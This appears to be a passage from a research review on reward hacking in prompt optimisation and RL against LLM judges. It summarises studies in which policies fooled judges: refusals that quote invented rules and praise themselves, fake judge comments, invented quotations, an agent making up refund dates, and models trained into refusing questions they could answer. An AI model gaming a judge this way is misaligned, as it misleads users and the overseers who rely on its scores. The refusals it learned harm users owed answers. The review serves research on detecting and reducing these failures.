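Teams often combine these methods, which compounds the errors. If a new prompt raises the share of persuasive answers from 2% to 10%, best-of-4 returns one 34% of the time instead of 8%. If the team later trains the model on the selected answers, the model can keep producing persuasive answers at a higher rate after the team removes the prompt.

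Short prompt edits can have large effects because they apply to every reply. If the nine-word instruction "tell the customer exactly when the money will arrive" raises the share of replies that promise a date from 4% to 100%, the KL divergence of the new reply distribution from the old one is at least log 25, or 3.2, which is slightly more than best-of-64 can produce.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between a prompt's worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that small edits can disturb how a model combines parts of its input even when its output stays the same. An edit that looks harmless on the test requests may therefore still affect how the model handles other requests.

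In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words (InfoQ, 2026). Weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in quality, but broader tests later found a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. No judge caused this failure, but an optimiser that tests hundreds of such edits has many more chances to accept one whose harm its tests miss.

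### Finding a real judge's errors

All these calculations start from known errors, but a team cannot work out from theory where its own judge errs. Wahi treats this as a separate problem that can be solved only by measurement.

Labelling a random sample of answers easily misses rare errors. If 0.1% of answers are wrong but persuade the judge, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. A GRPO run with 24,000 attempts, as in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, would produce about 24 of them even if training did not make them more common, and the judge would reward them all.

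Teams can learn more from their existing labels by keeping the judge's raw scores, because pass/fail verdicts don't show whether the bad answers the judge accepts score above or below the good ones. In the best-of-n example, true quality at n = 64 was either 27% or almost 100%, depending on which scored higher.

A team can also have the judge pick the best of n answers to the same requests, with n set to 4, 16 and 64, and have people label the picks. If true quality falls as n grows, the judge overrates something that the agent already produces. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune similarly uses true-quality scores to calculate the best n. Both methods need only the current agent, so a team can use them before training. But they cannot find the judge's errors on outputs that the agent does not yet produce, and a new prompt or new weights may lead the agent to produce such outputs.

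## Controlled experiments with prompt optimisers

In controlled experiments, prompt optimisers usually raise the score that guides them, sometimes by ten points or more. Most of these scores come from known answers or exact checks, so a persuasive wrong answer earns no credit. In experiments that used a model as the judge, the optimised prompts improved much less on some tasks, and many gained restrictions that nobody had asked for.

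### GEPA's results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and GRPO on Qwen3 8B, using six benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that need several Wikipedia articles to answer, and in HoVer the system has to find the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as mentioning a word at least three times. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of mathematics problems. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details.

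| Task | What the score measures | Test items | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Match with known answer | 300 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer | Known articles found | 300 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench | Instructions obeyed | 294 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME-2025 | Match with known answer | 30, five attempts each | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
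| LiveBench-Math | Match with known answer | About 123 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| PUPA | Reply quality and leaked details | 221 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |

The average rose from 45 to 55 with GEPA, to 49 with GRPO and to 48 with MIPROv2. The researchers used GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, only to compare prompt optimisers. On that model, GEPA raised the average from 53 to 65 and MIPROv2 raised it to 59. The experiments on GPT-4.1 Mini cost less than $500 in total.

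GEPA clearly leads GRPO on HotpotQA, by 19 points, and on HoVer, by 14. On LiveBench-Math its lead is less than one question. The gap on IFBench and GRPO's lead on AIME, which has only 30 problems, are also small enough to be chance. The averages alone do not show how much of the five-point gap on PUPA is noise, because PUPA's score is not a simple pass or fail.

GRPO may also have had too little training. Agrawal and colleagues gave it 24,000 runs per task and note that recent work often uses up to hundreds of thousands. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, although training the whole model on HoVer gave a similar gap. GEPA also had more information on the two search tasks, because its feedback named the articles that the system had failed to find. Part of GEPA's advantage may come from that feedback, and a team whose judge gives vague or mistaken reasons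 should expect a smaller advantage.

Code can score five of the six tasks. The likely exception is PUPA, where a model probably graded the quality of replies because open-ended requests have no single correct answer. GEPA's 11-point gain on PUPA may be real, but the same kind of score guided the search and measured the result. Without PUPA, GEPA's average lead over GRPO is still about six points. The main result therefore does not depend on a judge, so it provides little evidence about how safe it is to optimise against one.

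Exact scoring does not guarantee that a prompt will work on new requests, either. The IFBench test contained kinds of instruction that the training requests did not, although the checks were equally exact in both. When the researchers switched on GEPA's Merge step, the prompt that did best in training lowered Qwen3 8B's test score to 28.2, almost nine points below its score with the original prompt.

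### Repeated runs and rival methods

Agrawal and colleagues give one score for each method and task, so their results don't show how much scores would vary between runs of the optimiser. *PrefPO*, from researchers at the company Distyl AI, reports ten runs per method on nine reasoning tasks with known answers, using GPT-4o. GEPA averaged 87.0% and MIPROv2 87.3%, so GEPA's earlier lead did not recur. The company's own method, also called PrefPO, averaged 87.5%, and TextGrad, an older optimiser, 85.0%.

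The standard deviation of GEPA's scores across the ten runs ranged from 0.8 to 9.5 points depending on the task, and was largest on a task of identifying which person a pronoun refers to. On that task, an existing prompt with three worked examples scored 85.6%, higher than any optimiser's average. Across all nine tasks, such prompts averaged 82.9%, compared with 71.3% for a plain question, so most of the improvement over a plain question was available without any search.

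Wahi cites two further comparisons from 2026. By his account, Chang and Chen's *Naive Prompt Optimization* found that a simpler prompt search was competitive, and that GRPO did better on some tasks. In the second, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* by Liu and colleagues, RL was better at finding loopholes than methods that leave the weights unchanged, which is a reason for caution about RL. Wahi adds that a widely cited 25-fold gap comes from Liu and colleagues' example about social-media engagement and does not apply to RL in general.

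### Optimising with and without correct answers

PrefPO can run with or without correct answers, so it can be used to test how a judge performs without them. In each round, GPT-5 compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts. It picks the better set and explains its choice, and the optimiser rewrites the losing prompt. GPT-5 also saw the correct answers to 50 training questions in one version of the experiment, but had to judge correctness without them in the other.

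| Task | Plain question | PrefPO without answers | PrefPO with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun references | 54.8% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 80.7% | 91.5% |
| Film recommendations | 73.2% | 77.4% | 85.9% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 71.3% | 83.9% | 87.5% |

On the other six tasks, the two versions performed almost equally well. The judge without answers did much worse on the three tasks in the table, but its prompts still beat a plain question on all nine. On the pronoun task, giving it more training questions made no difference, and the researchers think GPT-5 could not reliably tell which set of answers was better. GPT-5 itself scores only 72% on those questions.

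This is weak guidance rather than reward hacking, since accuracy did not fall below its starting point. The test was also fairly gentle, because it lasted only 15 rounds and the researchers describe choosing the final prompt by its accuracy on separate labelled questions where they had them. A team with only a judge has no such check and might keep a prompt that the judge overrates.

### Reward hacking without training

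Before GEPA existed, researchers had found that reward hacking can occur without changing a model's weights. Wahi credits this finding to two 2024 papers, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* and *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, receives a score or comments, and writes another draft with that feedback in its context.

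The refund agent shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its first draft says the refund is on its way, and the judge marks it down for being vague about timing. The second draft promises the money by Friday and gets a higher score. None of the agent's tools can look up the date, so it could only address the judge's comment by making one up. This happened without anyone training the model or editing its standing instructions.

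In a single conversation, the damage from a mistake ends with the reply that contains it, but Wahi notes that a mistake in an optimised prompt carries over to later conversations. The later studies move from single conversations to optimised prompts, and some examine the text the optimiser wrote.

### Prompt hacking in PrefPO and TextGrad

*PrefPO* introduces the term "prompt hacking" for prompts that game the criteria instead of simply stating them. The researchers tested for it on 148 requests with requirements that code can check, such as a word limit or a fixed closing line. They chose requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. PrefPO and TextGrad rewrote each request separately, using a model's comments on the outputs. The test left out GEPA and MIPROv2, which look for one prompt to use on every request.

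A rewritten request counted as a hack if it restricted the format or structure of the answer more than the criteria did, to make a pass more likely. In one example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". In others, it lowered word limits or banned words that the original request allowed. Restrictions on content did not count, and neither did any that followed logically from the criteria. For example, if the criteria forbade the letter c, the rewritten request could also forbid the word "cat".

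GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times, and the majority verdict was final. The last two columns show how the prompts grew and how many of the 148 requests then passed every check in all 20 attempts.

| Version of the prompts | Flagged as hacks | Average length, original = 1 | Passed all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | – |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |
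| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 | 84.5% |

The first row gives reason to treat the flags with caution, because no optimiser had changed those prompts. GPT-4.1 flagged one prompt, which asks for business ideas for developing regions, because it also asks for the answer in English and the criteria do not mention a language. No person checked the flags. GPT-4.1 usually gave the same verdict all three times, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

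Longer prompts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, because it is instructed to examine every line. If all the flags on the original prompts were mistakes, and each further stretch of text of the same length carried the same 12.8% risk, the judge would flag about 26% of prompts at the length of PrefPO's minimal version, 47% at PrefPO's usual length and 87% at TextGrad's. These figures are close enough to the real ones that false alarms could explain much of the pattern. The calculation is rough, and examples like "exactly 65" sentences are real restrictions, but the difference between 37% and 86% does not by itself show that TextGrad hacks more than twice as often as PrefPO.

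It is also debatable how many of the real restrictions do harm. A prompt that asks for 280 words when the limit is 300 leaves a safety margin. The researchers argue that unnecessary restrictions make answers worse in ways that the checks miss, but they did not have people compare the answers. A restriction does harm when it removes something the user wanted. If the shop's rubric caps replies at 120 words and the optimiser's prompt caps them at 40, every reply will pass the length check, but many will have no room to answer the customer's second question.

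### What a reader can find in an optimised prompt

One argument for optimising prompts is that people can read the result, which they cannot do with a model's weights. Some of TextGrad's excesses are obvious to a reader. One request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with a set phrase. TextGrad's version of the prompt ran to 4,002 characters and banned apostrophes, contractions, quotation marks and accented letters. PrefPO's version passed the same checks in 350 characters.

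Reading an optimised prompt can also reveal memorised answers. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the prompt of an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first group of tasks and 195 after the second, and most of the new text was lessons named after particular tasks. The 103-line version contained details that seemed to come straight from its training tasks. The study also found that what GEPA learned on some tasks hurt the agent on others, which is consistent with memorisation.

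GEPA's standard instructions tell the rewriting model to collect all "niche and domain specific factual information" and put it in the prompt, because the agent may not have it later. For a refund agent, that could mean useful facts such as the returns policy, or irrelevant ones such as the price of one customer's kettle. The model has to predict which facts will matter again. A person who knows the shop can check its choices in a few minutes, at least while the prompt is short.

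An optimised prompt can also show where a higher score came from. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8% in one optimisation run. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the form the checker expected. The checker then accepted answers it would have rejected for their form, so at least part of the gain came from presentation. That part is useful if another program reads the answers, but has little value for a person who would have accepted either form.

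In each of these cases, a reviewer could see the problem by reading the prompt. Reading works less well when harmless-looking wording causes harmful behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for prompts that lower performance, and found one in which trivia made GPT-5 Mini much worse at mathematics. They attribute the damage to the combination of the trivia with a strict rule about the answer's format. A reviewer might well have deleted the trivia as clutter, but could hardly have predicted the damage. Because the search targeted harmful prompts, the result shows that such combinations exist, but not how often an ordinary optimiser finds one.

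A reviewer can also approve a flawed instruction because it describes good work. "Tell the customer exactly when the money will arrive" is sensible advice for an agent that can look up the date. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know that this agent cannot, and that the judge does not check the dates. Prompts that use words the judge scores highly are just as hard to spot, and a later section describes one that a company found in production.

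People may disagree when they judge prompts. For *PrefPO*, 16 researchers and engineers rated prompts for readability, level of detail and ease of maintenance. They rated PrefPO's prompts higher than TextGrad's (3.5 against 2.6 out of 6), but their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17). They were judging style, not looking for exploits, and people might agree more or less about exploits.

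Reading a prompt edit is therefore a useful way to catch copied details, needless bans and rules about format, but a poor way to predict behaviour. Wahi argues that reviewing an edit cannot replace reviewing the outputs it produces. He also warns that many small edits can add up to a large change, even when each edit is limited. For the refund agent, a reviewer could run the old and new prompts on the same 100 requests and count the replies that promise a date. A rise from 4 to 100 would be obvious, even if the new instruction had looked like an improvement.

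## Controlled experiments with reinforcement learning against a judge

When researchers train a model with RL against a judge, the judge's score almost always rises, often close to its maximum. In most of these experiments, true quality improved only briefly or not at all, and in many it fell. Stronger judges reduced the damage, as did a second model that criticised the answers. Patching a single flaw or taking a majority vote of similar judges helped little. Most of the experiments used small open models on mathematics, trivia or chat requests, and none trained an agent that works through many steps with tools. They are therefore better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it would happen to a refund agent.

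### Experiments with a gold model

Measuring true quality throughout a training run takes a lot of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a capable "gold" model in place of people. The gold model labels examples, a second model learns from those labels to score answers, and a policy trains against the second model. The gold model can then grade the policy at any point in training.

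The curves from Gao and colleagues became the standard picture of overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises at first and then falls. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) summarises two further results. Policies overoptimised less against larger reward models, and a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, but later researchers repeated the design with judges that read written instructions.

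### Judges with and without reasoning

Researchers at Meta and Yale ran a controlled experiment on ordinary chat requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of its scores to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold model's reasoning and then training with RL. They then used GRPO to train three small chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold model graded the results on 1,000 held-out requests.

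Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

A KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking either. The researchers trained one of the policies against the largest judge with four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and all four runs ended similarly. They note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty under the gold standard. A heavier penalty might still have worked, as it did in the earlier theoretical example.

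Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored much higher under the gold model. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The table compares five judges by their agreement with the gold model (Krippendorff's alpha) before any policy had trained against them.

| Judge | Agreement with gold model | Gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
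| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned only through RL | 0.86 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold model | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold model | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

A team that chose its judge by agreement would have picked the one with rubrics, and its policy would have hacked the reward. The gold model wrote these rubrics, one for each request, so poor rubric quality probably doesn't explain the hacking. Two judges with an agreement of 0.86 produced opposite results. The agreement test used answers from other models, none of which had been optimised to score well with the judge.

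How much the judge reasoned also mattered. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 980 tokens. Policies trained against the version that reasoned least hacked the reward most severely, and those trained against the version that reasoned most did best on average.

### High scores from deceptive answers

The researchers then read the answers that had earned such high gold scores. One policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay about good habits. Its refusals quoted made-up text from a rule that supposedly forbade the request, and added a favourable assessment of the refusal itself. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. The judge's instructions already required a very low score for such manipulative answers,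 and more specific warnings did not stop the gold model from accepting them.

Anyone who asked for an essay and got an invented rule would call the answer a failure. The high gold scores therefore show that the policy found answers that both the judge and the gold model wrongly scored highly. A judge that reasons like the gold model may share its weaknesses, so the same answer can exploit both. This may explain why copying the gold model's reasoning was so important, but the study did not test it directly.

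The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a model from outside the experiment that compares answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same policy scored about 90% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39% on the benchmark's harder requests. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder requests, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. It also relied on deception, for instance by adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met.

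A support agent could learn something similar, such as citing a returns policy that does not exist and then saying that it handled the case correctly. Grading it with another company's model might not reveal the problem. All the judges in these tests date from 2025. Newer ones may be harder to fool, and a team can easily check its own judge by having people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers.

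### School mathematics with known answers

In mathematics, researchers can measure true quality by checking solutions against the correct answer, so they do not need a gold model. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using eight judges in 12 model-judge pairings. The judges read the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. This table shows some of the results after 150 steps.

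| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy on held-out problems | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5B | Correct answers | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

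Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points at any stage in any of the 12 pairings. When the reward was based on correct answers, training improved the 1.5B policy by 5.4 points on a larger test of 500 problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. This policy therefore missed a gain under the judges that the same training could have produced. The 0.5B policy made no clear gain even with correct answers, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence against the judges. Its collapse to 2% under a judge is stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed at 32% when the reward was correct.

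The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang also shows how a team could mistake these runs for successes. With the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy on its own training attempts rose from 51% to 74%. The policy picks words at random in these attempts, which causes some careless errors. On held-out problems after 50 steps, its accuracy had risen by 23 points with random word choice, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable word. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. This helps if the deployed model also picks words at random, but a team will overstate the benefit if it compares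 random attempts before training with the most probable answers afterwards.

### How much a better judge helps

To compare judges, Wang measured how far each one's false-positive rate moved from its starting level towards 100%. Against the 0.5B policy, the rate moved 98% of the way for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 82% for the 3B and 37% for the 7B. Size was a poor predictor across model families, since the figure for 7B and 8B judges was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

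A judge's AUROC before training, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, was more informative. Across the 12 pairings, its correlation with this movement was −0.69, so policies tended to fool better judges less. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the relationship could be weak. Even the best judge, the 7B Qwen model, got much worse during training. It wrongly accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's bad answers at the start and 47% later, so a false-positive rate measured before training would have been about a third of the later rate.

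Some researchers think the gap in ability between judge and policy matters more than the judge itself. Wang planned two comparisons to test this, and the results of both went against it. In one, the policy that was further behind its judge in ability fooled it 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, which is another reason to replicate the results.

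### Steering away from narrow exploits

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the judge alone and change how the policy learns. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has a certain format. If the model's weights change slightly, the format breaks and the reward drops sharply. A correct answer should keep its reward through small changes in wording. Training can therefore avoid some exploits by avoiding places where the reward is very sensitive to the weights. The method maximises:

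average reward − γ × ‖∇Ĵ‖²

Ĵ is the judge's expected score, and its gradient ∇Ĵ measures how the score changes as each weight changes. ‖∇Ĵ‖² is large where the score is steep, and γ sets how heavily steepness is penalised. In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, then uses the difference to estimate how to move towards weights where the score is less steep.

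In one test, a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model trained on GSM8K against a 1.5B judge that was given the correct answers. Without the new term, the gradient grew just as reward hacking began, and true accuracy collapsed. The model kept its accuracy gains when the term was added. Ackermann and colleagues report that the method beat a KL penalty in every type of experiment they ran, including those with rule-based rewards and with reward models trained on human preferences. For the human-preference task, a GPT model decided which answers were better, so that comparison has the same weakness as other gold-model results.

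The mathematical argument assumes that actions vary continuously, but text is discrete. It also doesn't cover exploits that work in many different wordings. "By tomorrow", "on Friday" and "within two days" might all earn the refund agent the same score, so there may be no steep drop in score for the method to detect. The method looks more promising against formatting tricks than against plausible falsehoods.

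### Debate between two copies of the policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used larger models at Google DeepMind. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and the judge did not have the answers. In the ordinary set-up, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

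In the debate version, the policy also acted as a critic that argued the solution was wrong, and it learned from both roles. The judge read the solution and the critique before voting. If six of eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while training on correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by using a judge, or 45%. Staying near the peak is more valuable than the two extra points, because a team without correct answers cannot tell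 when to stop training.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early experiments without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Even with the limit, critics resorted to capital letters and quibbles about wording, and against a deliberately weakened judge they invented quotations. Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's decisions.

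Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a dishonest critic a problem in itself, because a team deploys only the solver's first answer. They are more concerned that the word limit stops the critic from explaining a subtle error. For the refund agent, a short critique might be enough, such as "No tool result shows when the money will arrive," which the judge could check against the trace. Complaints about tone can't be checked this way, so a critic could learn to win with objections that only sound reasonable. The study did not include debates on questions of taste.

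Several simpler measures failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy hacked it faster. Teams that use RULER may face the same problem, although RULER compares larger groups. Requiring numbered steps lowered accuracy, and a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Debate also made training less efficient, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch trained the solver.

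### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one comes first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges accept in mathematics, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. Training can reinforce such an answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

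exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of them that contain the flaw, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. Here are three invented flaws for the refund agent, with 256 replies per step:

| Flaw | Share of replies | Judge accepts | Accepted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refund date | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| Bare claim that the problem is solved | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |
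| Second question ignored | 10% | 5% | 1.3 |

The invented date should spread first, although the judge accepts the bare claim more readily and the agent ignores second questions more often. In the study's main runs, a flaw began to spread quickly after the judge had accepted 234 to 804 answers containing it. If the agent's flaws need 400 accepted answers, the invented date would reach that number in about 78 steps at its initial rate, while the other two flaws would each take more than 300 steps. The actual times would be shorter, because each reward makes the flaw more common.

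Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified that first flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's own habits alone identified it in 2. The researchers also did six runs with two flaws each, choosing pairs for which one of these simpler methods would pick the wrong flaw, and exposure identified the correct flaw in all six.

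The researchers had to plant these flaws because the original model produced only 19 of the empty answers in about 175,000 attempts, too few to spread in 300 steps. They fine-tuned it on data that included flawed answers, which made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 4% in the six later ones. The result shows which known flaw is likely to spread first when the policy already produces several. A team still has to discover the flaws, and exposure does not predict what happens after the first one spreads. In several runs, another flaw, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it.

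Judge accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation here too. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from graded 93.3% correctly, and the policy exploited that model in only one run. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but worse at rejecting empty ones.

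*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which the study also mentions, put known biases into judges that use rubrics, then recorded how soon the policy found each bias and how fast the hacking grew. These measurements describe a bias after a training run, whereas exposure gives a prediction beforehand.

### Hard requests and patched flaws

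In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. At the start, judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so GRPO gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, judges accepted almost two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. This fits the earlier calculation that GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, whether or not they are real. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

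A team could reduce the risk by leaving out requests that the agent almost never handles well, but it would also lose the requests the agent could learn most from. It could instead have people check the accepted answers to those requests, since there are few such answers.

Patching a known flaw helped very little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer. In two runs, the rule blocked the kind that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another kind instead, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. In the other two, the rule blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same kind as before. Exposure correctly predicted three of these four outcomes, so it can help a team decide what to patch next.

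Replacing the judge may help more. xVerify, a small judge built for checking mathematical answers, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model from 2026, accepted only one of the strings on more than 1% of problems. But the related, slightly larger Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol on 85% of problems, so a team cannot assume that a recent, larger model is safe.

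### What a model learns from a strict judge

A judge's wrong rejections can also do lasting harm. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept.

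At their normal settings, judges could be too lenient to teach the models when to abstain, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. In one setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The training set contained 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked that phrase, Llama correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had learned to withhold answers it still knew.

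To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed them by hand and kept everything else the same. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen former capitals when all 12 training answers passed and 90% when all 12 failed. With a stricter grader, four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make it refuse 85%. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

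Isolated grading mistakes had much less effect. When an artificial grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers with no pattern, the trained models repeated the rewarded wrong answers on the training questions. On new questions, the grader accepted their wrong answers no more often than chance. Grading mistakes tied to a recognisable kind of question or style of answer affected new answers much more. For example, in all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions.

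In the same way, if a strict judge often fails correct replies about gift cards, the refund agent may start passing every gift-card case to a person. Overall figures might not reveal this. In Yue and Vance's experiment, models trained by the judges refused about as many questions they could answer as models trained with equally strict random rejections (25.5 against 26.6 per 100). Only a breakdown by kind of question showed the difference, which a KL penalty applied throughout did not prevent.

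### Why a jury keeps shared errors

A majority vote works well if judges make independent mistakes. If each of five judges wrongly rejects 20% of good answers, the majority rejects only about 6%. But if all five reject the same answers, the majority still rejects 20%.

Yue and Vance's judges were closer to the second case, although they came from different laboratories. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A jury of five still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers about former capitals, and the models trained with it refused 85% to 95% of the questions in that category. The Meta and Yale experiment suggests that judges can also share wrong acceptances, since one policy's deceptive refusals fooled models from three families. Before paying for a jury, a team can use its labelled traces to check how often the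 judges make the same mistakes.

Yue and Vance got better results without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model, then rewarded the model for giving the most common answer, or for abstaining when the sampled answers disagreed too much. On new questions, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the models still answered about nine in ten of the questions about former capitals to which they knew the answer. The method suits short factual answers, which a program can match and count. It is harder to apply to replies to an upset customer, because two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common. It also cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

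## Field reports: agents whose prompts were tuned with judges

Dropbox, the bank Nubank and the delivery company DoorDash have all used tuned judges to improve agents, and all three report better results. Only Nubank measured its results in A/B tests with customers, and people edited those agents' prompts by hand. None of the three clearly shows that automatic optimisation against a judge improved anything measured without a judge. In a fourth report, an engineer who ran prompt optimisers on contract and code review mainly describes what went wrong.

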